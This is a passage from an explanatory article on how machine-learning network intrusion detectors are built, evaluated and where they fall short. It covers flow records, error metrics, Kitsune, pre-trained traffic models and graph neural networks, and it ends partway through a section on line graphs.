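# Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection: How Detectors Are Built and Where They Fail

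## Network traffic, intrusion detectors and how errors are counted

A network intrusion detector is software that monitors the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when some of it looks like an attack. Attacks include password guessing, scans for open services, malware transmission and floods of requests that knock a server offline. An intrusion prevention system also tries to block what it detects. Commercial detectors have existed since the 1990s, and the traditional kind compares traffic with rules that people write. For more than two decades, researchers have worked on models that instead learn from recorded traffic how to tell attacks from ordinary use.

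### Packets, flows and sensors

Computers exchange data in packets, small units with a header and a payload. The header holds delivery information, including the sender's and receiver's IP addresses and the port numbers that direct the data to a particular program on each machine. The payload holds a piece of the content, such as part of a web page or a fragment of malware.

Examining every packet on a fast link takes a lot of computing power, so many networks keep summaries called flow records. A flow is the set of packets exchanged between two endpoints over one connection or short period. A router or dedicated probe groups packets that share the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol, and records totals for each group, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. The usual record formats are NetFlow and IPFIX, which *Machine Learning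 in Intrusion Detection* (Husák, Manoj and Kumar, 2024) describes as the de facto standard for measuring high-speed networks. Flow records contain no payload, so the record of a remote login shows how long the session lasted and how much data moved, but not what the user typed. Most learned detectors take as input a list of numbers computed from traffic, called features, and many of these are fields of a flow record.

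A sensor collects the network traffic. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a 2012 draft from the US standards institute that is dated on products but still useful on architecture, describes two ways to install one. Traffic must pass through an inline sensor, as it does through a firewall, so the sensor can stop an attack. A passive sensor receives a copy of the traffic, either from a spanning port (a switch port that repeats everything going through the switch) or from a tap on the cable. Passive sensors do not slow the network down, but they cannot reliably stop attacks, and a busy switch may fail to copy some packets. Organisations usually put sensors at the boundaries between networks, for instance just behind the firewall that faces the internet, and traffic that never crosses a monitored point is not recorded.

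When a sensor detects something, it typically logs the time, the type and priority of the alert, the addresses, ports and protocols, the number of bytes transmitted and, if the payload is readable, the decoded requests and responses. Most products can also save packets after an alert.

### What encryption hides

Much of that detail depends on readable payloads, but most traffic is now encrypted. A network sensor cannot find an attack inside an encrypted connection unless it receives the decrypted content.

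Encryption leaves some information visible. TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections, encrypts the content and, in its current version 1.3, most of the opening handshake, including the server's certificate. The handshake still exposes the name of the site being visited. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues), a standard from March 2026, lets clients encrypt that name too, though the server's IP address or an unencrypted DNS query (the lookup that turns a name into an address) may still reveal the destination. QUIC, a newer protocol that carries web traffic, hides more of the connection's control information. *Manageability of the QUIC Transport Protocol* (Kühlewind and Trammell, 2022) lists what an observer can still read: the ports, the protocol version, connection identifiers and the first handshake message, including any unencrypted site name. The packet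 numbers and nearly everything after the handshake are unreadable. In all these cases, an observer can still count the packets, measure their sizes and time them.

This is one reason research has moved from payloads to flow records. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) also cites privacy rules and the volume of traffic. The change has made some older work hard to apply. KDD'99, a dataset that researchers still use, contains features such as the number of login attempts and whether a login succeeded. Husák and colleagues point out that an operator today would have to get those values from the target machine's logs, because they can no longer be read from network traffic.

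Organisations can recover some visibility into encrypted traffic on their own premises. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025) covers methods including passive decryption and "break and inspect". Passive decryption requires access to the keys. In break and inspect, a device ends the encrypted connection, examines the content and opens a second encrypted connection to the server.

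### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors

A signature rule is a hand-written pattern that raises an alert when traffic matches it. Two widely used programs, Snort and Suricata, run such rules. NIST gives the example of a rule that looks for an email attachment named "freepics.exe", which is a mark of one known piece of malware. An attacker who renames the file "freepics2.exe" evades the rule. Rules can be subtler, since Snort and Suricata also track connections and apply thresholds. But someone must first study the attack and write down what distinguishes it, and a rule that matches content works only if the content is readable. When a rule does raise an alert, the analyst knows at once which attack the rule was written for.

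A supervised classifier is a model trained on traffic labelled benign or malicious. The developer computes the same features for every flow, then runs a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, explains that traffic is harder to label than photographs because even experts struggle to verify what a connection was for, different detectors contradict one another, and an infected machine produces both legitimate and malicious traffic. Most public datasets therefore come from test networks, where the experimenters launch the attacks themselves and so know which traffic is malicious.

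An anomaly detector is a model that is trained on traffic presumed to be normal and flags departures from it. It needs no examples of attacks, but the traffic recorded during training, which typically lasts days or weeks, must be representative and free of attacks. Both conditions are hard to guarantee. NIST gives the example of a maintenance job that transfers large files once a month. If the training period misses the job, its next run will probably trigger an alert. If an intruder is already active during training, the model learns the intruder's activity as normal. Some products continuously update what they treat as normal to keep it current, but an attacker can then start with very little activity and increase it slowly enough to avoid an alert.

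Machine learning is meant mainly to detect attacks that no rule covers, and it should also save some of the work of maintaining rules and thresholds by hand. An anomaly detector targets new attacks directly, on the assumption that they will look unusual. A supervised classifier can detect a new attack only if it resembles something in the training data, and new attacks do not reliably do so. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested four classifiers that caught nearly every flow from familiar attack families. When a family was left out of training, they caught on average between 22.8% and 76.2% of its flows, depending on the model. A rule set with no rules for those attacks might have caught none of them, so this is a gain, but it is well short of what the scores on familiar attacks suggest.

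### From the sensor to the analyst

Suppose an attacker tries to guess the password for remote login on a company's server. The attacker opens a short connection for every guess or every few guesses, and a passive sensor behind the firewall receives copies of the packets. A signature rule counts the connections from the attacker's address and fires when the count passes a threshold. The sensor then sends an alert to a management server, which collects alerts from all the sensors. The management server forwards the alert to a console or to security information and event management (SIEM) software, which puts it alongside records from other systems, including the login log of the server under attack.

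The alert then reaches the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates alerts and responds to intrusions. The analyst sees from the rule's name that the alert is for password guessing, and checks the login log to see whether any guess succeeded. If one did, the analyst may take the server off the network and reset the account. But the address may belong to the company's own backup program, which has been retrying an expired password all night. In that case the alert is a benign trigger, meaning that it correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. The analyst closes the alert and may adjust the rule so that it does not fire again the next night.

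With a learned detector, the same attack is spread over many flow records, and a model that judges each record separately will produce a stream of alerts unless additional software groups them. Many models also output only "attack" or "benign". Husák and colleagues argue that this leaves out the details an analyst works from, which differ by attack. For a scan across many machines, the analyst needs the source address and the port, whereas for a flood from thousands of machines, the target matters and the list of sources is nearly useless. Anomaly alerts are even harder to interpret, since the analyst learns only that something departed from the usual pattern. Husák and colleagues doubt that software for explaining a model's output solves the problem, because the features it identifies are often too abstract to investigate.

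### Counting errors

Researchers score a detector by running it on traffic whose true labels they know and counting four outcomes. In an invented example, the test set holds 10,000 flows, 100 of them from attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack flows | 30 (true positives) | 70 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Benign flows | 20 (false positives) | 9,880 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
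| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all flows that the detector sorts correctly: (30 + 9,880) / 10,000, or 99.1%. That sounds excellent for a detector that has missed 70 of 100 attack flows. A program that never raised an alert at all would score 99.0%. The other common measures separate the two kinds of error:

- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of attack items that the detector flags: 30 / 100 = 30%.
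- The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags: 20 / 9,900 = 0.2%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: 30 / 50 = 60%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two: 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.40.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of attack and benign items sorted correctly: (30% + 99.8%) / 2 = 64.9%. The program that never raised an alert would get 50%.

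Balanced accuracy falls when a detector misses attacks, but it can stay high when most alerts are false. If a second detector caught all 100 attack flows and had a false-positive rate of 2%, its balanced accuracy would be 99%. It would also raise 198 false alerts beside the 100 correct ones, so about two alerts in three would waste an analyst's time. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would be only about 34%. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is malicious, so it falls when a detector moves from a test set rich in attacks to a network where they are rare.

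Most models output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it becomes an alert. A higher threshold gives fewer false alerts but usually more missed attacks, so recall means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Zaro, for example, set each model's threshold so that 99% of a separate sample of benign flows scored below it. This targets a 1% false-positive rate for every model, which makes their recall comparable.

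Averages also need care when a model has to name the type of attack. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, tested a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset with one benign class and nine attack classes. Weighted recall, in which each class counts in proportion to its size, was 80.5%. Balanced accuracy, in which all ten classes count equally, was 38.2%. Benign flows make up about 87% of the dataset and the worms class has only 174 flows, so results on worms barely affect the weighted figure. The lower figure does not mean that the model missed most attacks, because many of its mistakes were confusing one type of attack with another. When it only had to separate attacks from benign traffic, its balanced accuracy was 99.3%.

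Nearly all published scores count flows, but an analyst deals with attacks, and one attack can produce many flows. A detector that flags only ten of the thousand flows in a scan has a recall of 1% on that scan, yet it may still have given adequate warning. A detector may also catch every flow of a large flood, miss the single connection that carries stolen data out of the network, and still have a recall close to 100%.

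### Near-perfect scores and limited use

Published results on the public test sets leave little room for improvement. Campos lists many studies with accuracy above 98% or 99%, including one that reports 100% for a single decision tree on UNSW-NB15. Such figures are easy to obtain. Campos reached an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017, another popular dataset, by following the usual procedure with a random forest on default settings.

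Despite this apparent success, intrusions remain common, and Campos notes that organisations often discover them only after weeks or months. Practitioners have not replaced their rules with machine learning either. According to Goldschmidt and Chudá, only a fraction of monitoring and threat detection teams relied on it in the early 2020s. When Husák and colleagues searched GitHub for learned detectors, the vast majority of the projects could process prepared datasets but not live traffic. They found one technologically mature open-source system, Slips, from the Czech Technical University in Prague. In their assessment, commercial products advertise machine learning mostly for anomaly detection or broader detection-and-response tools, not as a replacement for a conventional intrusion detector.

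There are two broad explanations for the gap. One, which Campos holds, is that the scores poorly predict how a detector will perform outside its test set. The other is that detectors work about as well as their scores suggest but lack other things a SOC needs, such as informative alerts and settings that staff can adjust. Husák and colleagues lean towards the second. They conclude that learned detectors catch attacks better than traditional ones but need more expert labour and are harder to configure and understand, although they observe that studies seldom compare the two kinds directly. Both explanations could be true, and another high score on a public dataset would not show how much each contributes.

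## How detectors learn from flow and packet statistics

Software must turn packets into numbers before a model can classify traffic, and later steps can't recover any information those numbers leave out. Detector designs differ mainly in which numbers they use. Many models use one summary per connection. Others use running averages that are updated with every packet, or the packets' raw bits and bytes.

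### From packets to a flow record

Suppose a client contacts a server and the sensor records five packets:

| Time | Sender | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | client | 60 bytes |
| 20 ms | server | 60 bytes |
| 40 ms | client | 500 bytes |
| 90 ms | server | 1,400 bytes |
| 100 ms | client | 60 bytes |

All five packets travel between the same two addresses and ports, so the software puts both directions into one record. The client sent 60 + 500 + 60 = 620 bytes, and the server sent back 60 + 1,400 = 1,460. The flow lasted 100 ms. The gaps between packets were 20, 20, 50 and 10 ms, with a mean of 25 ms.

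CICFlowMeter, a free program from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, computes roughly 80 numbers of this kind for each flow. The institute used it to produce CIC-IDS2017. In the corrected version of that dataset, Zaro removed addresses, ports, timestamps and columns that never vary, and had 82 features left. They cover:

- the number and size of packets in each direction, including the smallest, largest and mean size;
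- the flow's duration and the gaps between packets;
- rates, such as bytes per second;
- TCP control information, such as the flags that open and close a connection and the amount of data each side is initially ready to receive;
- how long the flow stayed active between pauses, and how long the pauses lasted.

A flow record loses most of the order of events. If the server's two packets swapped places, with the 1,400 bytes at 20 ms and the 60 bytes at 90 ms, every total and average in the example would stay the same. The record also contains nothing about other connections, yet El Mahdaouy and colleagues point out that the evidence of many attacks is spread over several flows and hosts, and over minutes to days. When malware contacts its controller at regular intervals, for example, each contact may look like an ordinary web request, and only the repetition is suspicious. The totals are also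 incomplete until the flow ends, so a detector that waits for them will raise its alert after the connection has closed.

### Tree ensembles and the alert threshold

A decision tree classifies a flow through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mean gap between packets is below 30 ms and then whether the client sent more than 600 bytes. The training algorithm tries many features and cut-off values and keeps the question that best separates attack flows from benign ones. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups. The answers for a new flow lead to an endpoint of the tree, and the flow's score is the share of attacks among the training flows that ended there.

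A single deep tree tends to memorise random quirks in its training data. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging the predictions of many trees, each of which learns from a different random sample of flows and considers only a random subset of features at each split. Boosting instead adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier trees combined. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosting.

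Zaro describes tree ensembles as the strongest and most widely used models for flow features, and used two of them: a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees, each at most eight levels deep. Scoring a flow takes little computation. The XGBoost model makes at most 300 × 8 = 2,400 comparisons and adds up the results, which an ordinary processor can do without a graphics card. Trees also don't need rescaled features, so bytes and milliseconds can be used as they are.

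Zaro turned scores into alerts with the 99th-percentile threshold described earlier, computed from 20,000 benign validation flows held out of training. On other benign flows drawn at random from the same recordings, the false-positive rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the 1% target. When Zaro instead trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, with a gap of at most a few days, the rate rose to 1.6% for the random forest and 1.4% for XGBoost. A threshold chosen this way therefore needs regular checking. It also depends on the validation traffic being benign, because undetected attacks in that sample would raise the threshold and hide similar attacks later.

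### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its middle layer holds fewer values than the input, so the network has to compress each record and then reconstruct it, which it can do only by exploiting regularities. If bytes sent and packets sent normally rise together, for example, the middle layer can store one number for both. The network will probably do a poor job of reconstructing a flow with thousands of packets and hardly any bytes, and the size of the error serves as an anomaly score.

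The usual measure of reconstruction error is the root mean squared error. For an input with *n* features *x*₁ … *x*ₙ and a reconstruction *y*₁ … *y*ₙ, it is √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² / *n*). If the input is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and the reconstruction is (0.2, 0.5, 0.4), the squared errors are 0, 0.01 and 0.04, and the score is √(0.05 / 3), or about 0.13.

Zaro's autoencoder compresses the 82 features to 64 values and then 16, then expands them back to 64 and 82. It trains only on benign flows, and its threshold follows the same rule as the classifiers' thresholds. An attack with ordinary sizes and timings can still have a low score. An autoencoder that takes single flow records also lacks all the information those records omit, including the order of packets and the link to other flows.

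### Kitsune

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) is an autoencoder-based detector built to run on cheap routers. It scores every packet as it arrives instead of waiting for a flow to end, and it represents each packet by the recent behaviour of the machines involved.

To do this cheaply, Kitsune does not store past packets. For each stream of traffic it keeps a weight *w* (a count of packets that fades with time), a fading sum of their sizes, a fading sum of the squared sizes and the time of the last update. When a packet arrives after a gap of Δt seconds, the program multiplies the stored values by 2^(−λΔt), where λ sets the speed of fading, and then adds the new packet. The weight thus becomes

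1 + *w* · 2^(−λΔt).

Suppose a stream has a weight of 4 and packets of 100 bytes, so the stored sum is 400 bytes. After 2 seconds of silence, a 1,400-byte packet arrives. With λ = 1, which gives a short memory of past traffic, the old values shrink to a quarter. The new weight is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, the new sum is 100 + 1,400 = 1,500 bytes, and the mean packet size is 750 bytes. With λ = 0.01, which gives a longer memory, the old values barely shrink, so the weight is about 4.94 and the mean is about 363 bytes.

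For each value of λ, Kitsune computes 23 features from four groupings of traffic: all traffic from the sender's combination of hardware and IP address, all traffic from its IP address, all traffic it sends to the same receiver, and all traffic it sends to that receiver over the same ports.

| Quantity | Groupings | Statistics | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet size | all four | mean, standard deviation | 8 |
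| Packet size in both directions together | same receiver; same receiver and ports | combined mean, combined variance, covariance, correlation | 8 |
| Number of packets | all four | fading count | 4 |
| Gaps between packets | same receiver | fading count, mean, standard deviation | 3 |

Kitsune repeats this for λ = 5, 3, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which Mirsky and colleagues describe as windows of 100 ms, 500 ms, 1.5 seconds, 10 seconds and 1 minute. This gives 23 × 5 = 115 features per packet.

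Kitsune next divides the features among many small autoencoders. During an initial period, it measures which features rise and fall together and groups them accordingly, up to a maximum group size that the user chooses. Each group gets its own autoencoder, whose middle layer has three quarters as many values as its input. This takes much less computation than using one autoencoder for all 115 features, which would need about 20,000 multiplications per packet. If the features fell into 23 groups of five, the small autoencoders and the final one described below would together need about 1,750.

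Each small autoencoder produces one reconstruction error. A final autoencoder takes these errors as input, and its own reconstruction error is the packet's anomaly score. This score is more informative than a simple sum of the errors because if two errors normally rise together on a busy network, a rise in only one can be a stronger sign of trouble than a rise in both. The program trains on each packet once and then discards it.

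The user can set the threshold at the highest score from the training period, perhaps multiplied by a safety factor. A single outlier packet during training could then make the detector much less sensitive. Mirsky and colleagues also suggest fitting a probability distribution to the training scores and raising an alert when a new score is very unlikely under it.

The design suits attacks that change traffic volume or timing. Mirsky and colleagues tested it on a network of surveillance cameras, where an attacker who secretly relays the video adds small delays to legitimate packets. Kitsune can register these delays even if none of the attacker's own packets pass the sensor. But it has no access to payloads, and older packets quickly lose their influence on its statistics. Even at λ = 0.01, a packet's weight halves every 100 seconds and falls below 2% after ten minutes, so malware that contacts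 its controller once an hour leaves practically no trace from one contact to the next. Like other anomaly detectors, Kitsune also needs training traffic free of attacks. Mirsky and colleagues consider this a practical assumption for camera networks, but recommend a signature-based detector if there is serious concern that an intruder is already present.

### Packets as bits

Flow features and Kitsune's statistics both depend on an expert's idea of what matters. Holland, Feamster and colleagues (2020), in *New Directions in Automated Traffic Analysis*, tried to remove that dependence with nPrint, a program that gives the model every bit of a packet's headers.

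Headers vary in length and type, so if a program wrote out the bits in order, the 200th bit would mean different things in a TCP packet and a UDP packet (UDP is a simpler protocol that sends data without first opening a connection). nPrint therefore reserves a fixed place for every header at its maximum length: 480 positions for IPv4, 480 for TCP, 64 for UDP and 64 for ICMP, the protocol for network control messages. Each position holds 1 or 0 if the packet has that header, and −1 if it does not. The user can add a chosen number of payload bytes. To describe several packets, nPrint joins their rows, so five packets with places for IPv4, TCP and UDP give 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 features.

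Holland and colleagues' system, nPrintML, passes these features to AutoGluon, a program that trains more than 50 models of six types, including tree ensembles and neural networks, and combines the best. Because each position in the feature vector always has the same meaning, an engineer can look up which header fields a model relied on.

This representation keeps details that flow records discard, such as the order of optional TCP fields, which differs between operating systems. But packet headers do not record when the sensor received the packet, and Holland and colleagues leave timing across several flows as an open problem. Complete headers also include addresses, ports and sequence numbers, which a model can use to recognise particular machines instead of behaviour. Holland and colleagues removed these fields when they trained a model to identify operating systems. Both nPrintML and Kitsune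 had very high published scores, but in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues later retested the trained models and judged neither credible.

### Pre-trained traffic models

Labelled attacks are scarce, so developers try to make use of the plentiful unlabelled traffic by pre-training models on it, much as language models are pre-trained on ordinary text. The model first learns general patterns from this traffic. Developers then fine-tune it, which means adjusting it for a specific task with a smaller labelled set.

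*ET-BERT* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential example, adapts the language model BERT to network traffic. Its input is bursts, which are consecutive packets in the same direction within a flow. Each pair of adjacent bytes is treated as a "word", giving a vocabulary of 65,536 words. A transformer then processes up to 512 words at once. This type of neural network represents each item in a sequence by combining information from the other items, using learned weights.

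Lin and colleagues pre-trained the model on about 30 GB of traffic using two tasks. In one, the software selects 15% of the words and hides most of them, and the model predicts the originals from context. In the other, the model predicts whether two half-bursts belong together. For fine-tuning, the input is either a single packet or five consecutive packets from a flow. Lin and colleagues removed the IP header and port numbers so that the model could not rely on them.

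In tests by Lin and colleagues, pre-training raised F1 from 56% to 94% on a task of recognising 17 applications with at most 100 training examples each. Most of their tasks involved identifying applications or services, not detecting attacks. The exception was a dataset with ten kinds of malware and ten benign applications, where F1 reached 99.3%. They note that much of the malware traffic contained unencrypted data, which makes it easier to classify.

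It is less clear what such a model can learn from encrypted bytes, which should look random. Lin and colleagues argue that real ciphers are imperfectly random, but their test results are no evidence of a pattern in the encrypted content. They ran 15 statistical tests on each of five ciphers and took a p-value of 1 to mean perfect randomness and lower values to reveal patterns. In fact, perfectly random data produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only one of the 75 results is below 0.01, about what chance would give. The model may instead rely on TCP header fields, unencrypted handshake messages or other readable parts of the packets.

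*Traffic-MoE* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It compared several models on classifying traffic that uses only TLS 1.3 into ten types of service. The pre-trained models ET-BERT, NetGPT and TrafficFormer all had macro-F1 scores, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, below 0.39. AppScanner, a random forest that uses 54 packet statistics, scored 0.93.

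Zhou and colleagues' own model, Traffic-MoE, also scored 0.93. For each of a flow's first ten packets, it takes 11 bytes of metadata, including length, direction and arrival gap, and 40 bytes of payload. It scored 0.92 with only the metadata and 0.49 with only the payload. For attacks on medical devices, its macro-F1 was 0.88 with both inputs, 0.85 with metadata alone and 0.42 with payload alone. In both cases, most of the useful information was in the sizes, directions and timing that simpler detectors already use.

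Pre-training can still help. In the medical-device test, which covered 18 attacks, Traffic-MoE scored 0.88 with pre-training and 0.82 without it, while AppScanner scored 0.64. Some of the gain from pre-training may be specific to this dataset, because the pre-training data included other sessions from it. *Talk Like a Packet* (Mayhoub, Foh and colleagues, 2026) also found that pre-trained traffic models perform well when few labelled examples are available.

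Newer models organise their input in different ways. According to *NetVAD* (2026), NetGPT and Lens adapt designs that generate text, MM4flow combines bytes with transmission patterns, and netFound processes packets, bursts and whole flows at separate levels. Nearly all the research has evaluated these models with labelled data. Little research has examined whether their representations of traffic also help an anomaly detector that trains only on benign flows.

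### Flow records as text and as sequences

A general-purpose language model can also classify flows if software first writes each record as text. The five-packet example might become "BYTES_OUT=620 BYTES_BACK=1460 DURATION_MS=100". Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, did this with 29 flow features and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, by training a small set of added weights, 0.82% of the total. Unlike XGBoost, the language model receives the feature names, but the text contains no more information about the traffic than the numbers do. The model also has to learn from examples that 1460 is larger than 620.

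On test flows from the same network, RoBERTa and XGBoost were statistically tied. XGBoost did much better on another network, while RoBERTa did better when Atif and Ali altered the attack flows to evade detection. In an earlier study they summarise, Mehavilla and colleagues compared XGBoost with three language models of up to about a billion parameters (adjustable weights) on traffic from smart devices. XGBoost scored slightly higher, with an F1 of about 0.97 against 0.96. The language models came close to their best results with only 10,000 examples per class, fewer than other neural networks needed.

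In the other comparison, Bui, Boffa and colleagues found that a fine-tuned BERT beat the best conventional model by about five percentage points of weighted accuracy. Their inputs included payloads, which often contain words and commands and so give a language model more usable information than flow records do. A much larger model, Mistral-7B, did no better than BERT, and models prompted without fine-tuning did substantially worse. These studies used small models by current standards, so we can infer little from them about how well the strongest language models would do.

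Shah, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Scaling*, address a different weakness, which is that detectors treat each flow in isolation. They gave a transformer 32 flow records at a time. Most windows mixed unrelated connections when the records were grouped only by time order. Drawing all 32 from the same session instead more than doubled macro-F1. The best small model, with 0.65 million parameters, reached 0.95. Two general language models, with 149 million and 494 million parameters, scored about 0.80 on the same sessions.

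Shah and colleagues drop every session with fewer than 32 flows, so the detector never examines short sessions. The doubled score therefore comes from a different selection of traffic than the score it is compared with. In two of their three datasets, a session also contains only traffic with the same addresses, ports and protocol. An attacker who guesses passwords normally uses a new source port for each connection, so the guesses would count as separate sessions and might never reach the model.

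### Running costs

Published speeds come from different machines and count different things, so they allow only a rough comparison:

| System | Measured on | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | one core of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer | 5,400 packets/s |
| Kitsune | one core of a desktop PC | 37,300 packets/s |
| nPrint, conversion to bits only | one processor thread | about 25,000 packets/s |
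| Shah and colleagues' small transformer | model only | about 400,000 flow records/s |
| ModernBERT, 149 million parameters | model only | 3,300 flow records/s |
| Qwen2.5, 494 million parameters | model only | 5,200 flow records/s |

A full 10 Gbit/s link with packets of 800 bytes carries about 1.6 million packets per second. Kitsune could not keep up with such a link on a single core, but the eight cameras in Mirsky and colleagues' test network sent fewer than 3,000 packets per second in total, which it can handle on the Raspberry Pi. Kitsune also needs about 1 MB of memory for every 1,000 connections it tracks, so an attacker can exhaust the memory by sending packets from random addresses unless the user sets a limit.

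Holland and colleagues ran 16 copies of nPrint in parallel and processed about 8 Gbit/s of live traffic with almost no loss. That covers only converting the packets. Classifying them takes additional time, which depends heavily on the choice of model. When they identified types of network device, their most accurate combination of models had an F1 of 95.4% and took 267 seconds to classify the test set, while another combination had an F1 of 95.2% and took 3 seconds.

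Transformers need more computation because they relate every item in a sequence to every other, and El Mahdaouy and colleagues note that this work grows with the square of the sequence's length. Fine-tuning ET-BERT takes only one graphics card, but the model then has to process hundreds of byte pairs for each flow. Traffic-MoE reduces the load by sending each item through only a few of the model's specialised parts, or "experts", which Zhou and colleagues say raises throughput by 70%. Neural detectors can be reasonably fast if their designers prioritise speed. The system in *IDSMorph* (2026), which adjusts its decision boundaries as traffic changes, processed 145.6 MB per second, or about 1.2 Gbit/s, and used at most 559 MB of memory.

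Running a large model on only part of the traffic reduces the computation required. Zhou and colleagues propose a lightweight filter at the edge of the network that handles obvious threats and passes suspicious or encrypted flows to the larger model, Traffic-MoE. Since most traffic is now encrypted, Traffic-MoE would still receive most of it unless the filter also selected among encrypted flows.

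## How detectors learn from graphs of connections

Most of the detectors described so far judge a flow by its own size and timing. Graph-based detectors also use information about which machines the flow connects and what else those machines are doing.

### Patterns across connections

When an attacker scans a network for machines that accept remote logins, each attempt is a short connection of a few packets, much like the one a laptop makes when it tries to reach a printer that is off. The scan is unusual because one machine contacts hundreds of others within minutes.

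A botnet, a group of infected machines under common control, leaves a different pattern, in which many machines with little else in common contact the same server. *Detecting Unknown Encrypted Malicious Traffic in Real Time* (Fu, Li and Xu, 2023) gives the example of spam bots. A single connection from a bot can look like legitimate email, but the bot makes many more connections to mail servers than an ordinary client does.

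Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from a machine they already control to others on the same network, usually in search of more valuable machines and data. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) explains that it is hard to write rules for because intruders often use the same remote-management tools as the company's own administrators, so a rule that flags the tools also flags the administrators. The machines an intruder connects to can be more revealing. *CyberGFM* (2026) gives the example of a user in the human resources department who logs in as an administrator on the domain controller, the server that manages accounts on a Windows network. The login may have an ordinary size and duration, but that user has no normal reason to make it.

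Sensors at the edge of a network miss connections between machines inside it, so detectors of lateral movement usually use login logs or internal flow records.

### E-GraphSAGE on four hosts

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. In a flow graph, the nodes are hosts and each edge is a flow with its features attached. Suppose a network has four hosts, A to D, and a sensor records five flows. Each has two features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

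| Flow | Bytes | Duration | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0.1 | 0.1 | scan |
| A → C | 0.1 | 0.1 | scan |
| A → D | 0.1 | 0.1 | scan |
| B → C | 0.1 | 0.1 | status check |
| B → C | 0.7 | 0.4 | file transfer |

A model that receives only these features cannot tell the scan from the status check, because the numbers are identical.

A graph neural network (GNN) represents each host or connection partly by combining information from its neighbours, a process known as message passing. An influential example for intrusion detection is E-GraphSAGE, which Lo, Layeghy and colleagues (2021), in *E-GraphSAGE*, adapted from a general-purpose GNN. It works in four steps:

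1. Every host starts with the same vector, or list of numbers. It contains only ones and is as long as the list of flow features, so here it is (1, 1).
2. Each host averages the features of its flows. A and D get (0.1, 0.1), while B and C get (0.3, 0.2).
3. A learned layer combines the host's vector with this average. Suppose it computes 1 − 2 × bytes − 3 × duration, where the 1 comes from the starting vector, and replaces negative results with zero. A and D then get 0.5, and B and C get 0. The real layer does 128 such calculations for each host.
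4. For each flow, the model joins the vectors of its two endpoints. The scan of B becomes (0.5, 0) and the status check becomes (0, 0). A final layer turns the joined vector into a probability for each class.

The scan and the status check now have different representations, so the final layer can separate them. In symbols, the update is:

*a*ᵥ = (1 / *n*ᵥ) Σ *e*ᵤᵥ

*h*ᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ(*W*⁽ᵏ⁾ · [*h*ᵥ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ ‖ *a*ᵥ])

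*z*ᵤᵥ = [*h*ᵤ⁽ᴷ⁾ ‖ *h*ᵥ⁽ᴷ⁾]

Here *v* is the host whose vector the model is updating, *u* is a host that shares a flow with it, and *e*ᵤᵥ is the list of that flow's features. Σ sums over all *n*ᵥ flows of host *v*, so *a*ᵥ is the average of those flows' feature lists. The vector of host *v* after layer *k* is *h*ᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾, and *h*ᵥ⁽⁰⁾ is the starting vector of ones. ‖ joins two lists end to end, *W*⁽ᵏ⁾ is a table of weights that training adjusts, and σ replaces negative values with zero. *K* is the number of layers, which is two in Lo and colleagues' model, and *z*ᵤᵥ is the vector that represents the flow.

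The example also shows some weaknesses. A and D get the same value, although A contacted three hosts and D only received one flow, because averaging discards the number of flows, which is the clearest sign of a scan. The two flows from B to C also get the same vector, although one is a file transfer, because a flow's own features affect its vector only through its endpoints' averages.

A second layer does not help if the model follows the published formula exactly. Lo and colleagues describe two layers as covering neighbours of neighbours, but the flow features never change, so the second layer receives the same averages as the first. *Anomal-E* (Caville, Lo and colleagues, 2022) restates the formula with the neighbour's vector joined to the flow's features before averaging. A second layer can then distinguish A from D, because their neighbours have different values.

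The choice of nodes also affects which flows the model can link. In their tests, Lo and colleagues made each combination of address and port a separate node. A client normally uses a new port for every connection, so the three scan flows would start from three different nodes, and the model could not link them through their sender. Flows to the same service would still share a node, so this design is better suited to detecting floods against one server than scans across many.

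### Flows as nodes

Most GNNs are designed to classify nodes, but an intrusion detector has to classify flows. One solution is a line graph, in which every flow becomes a node. A line graph links two flows if they share a host (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, 2026). The five flows in the example become five nodes with eight links. Each flow keeps its own features, so the file transfer and the status check no longer look the same.

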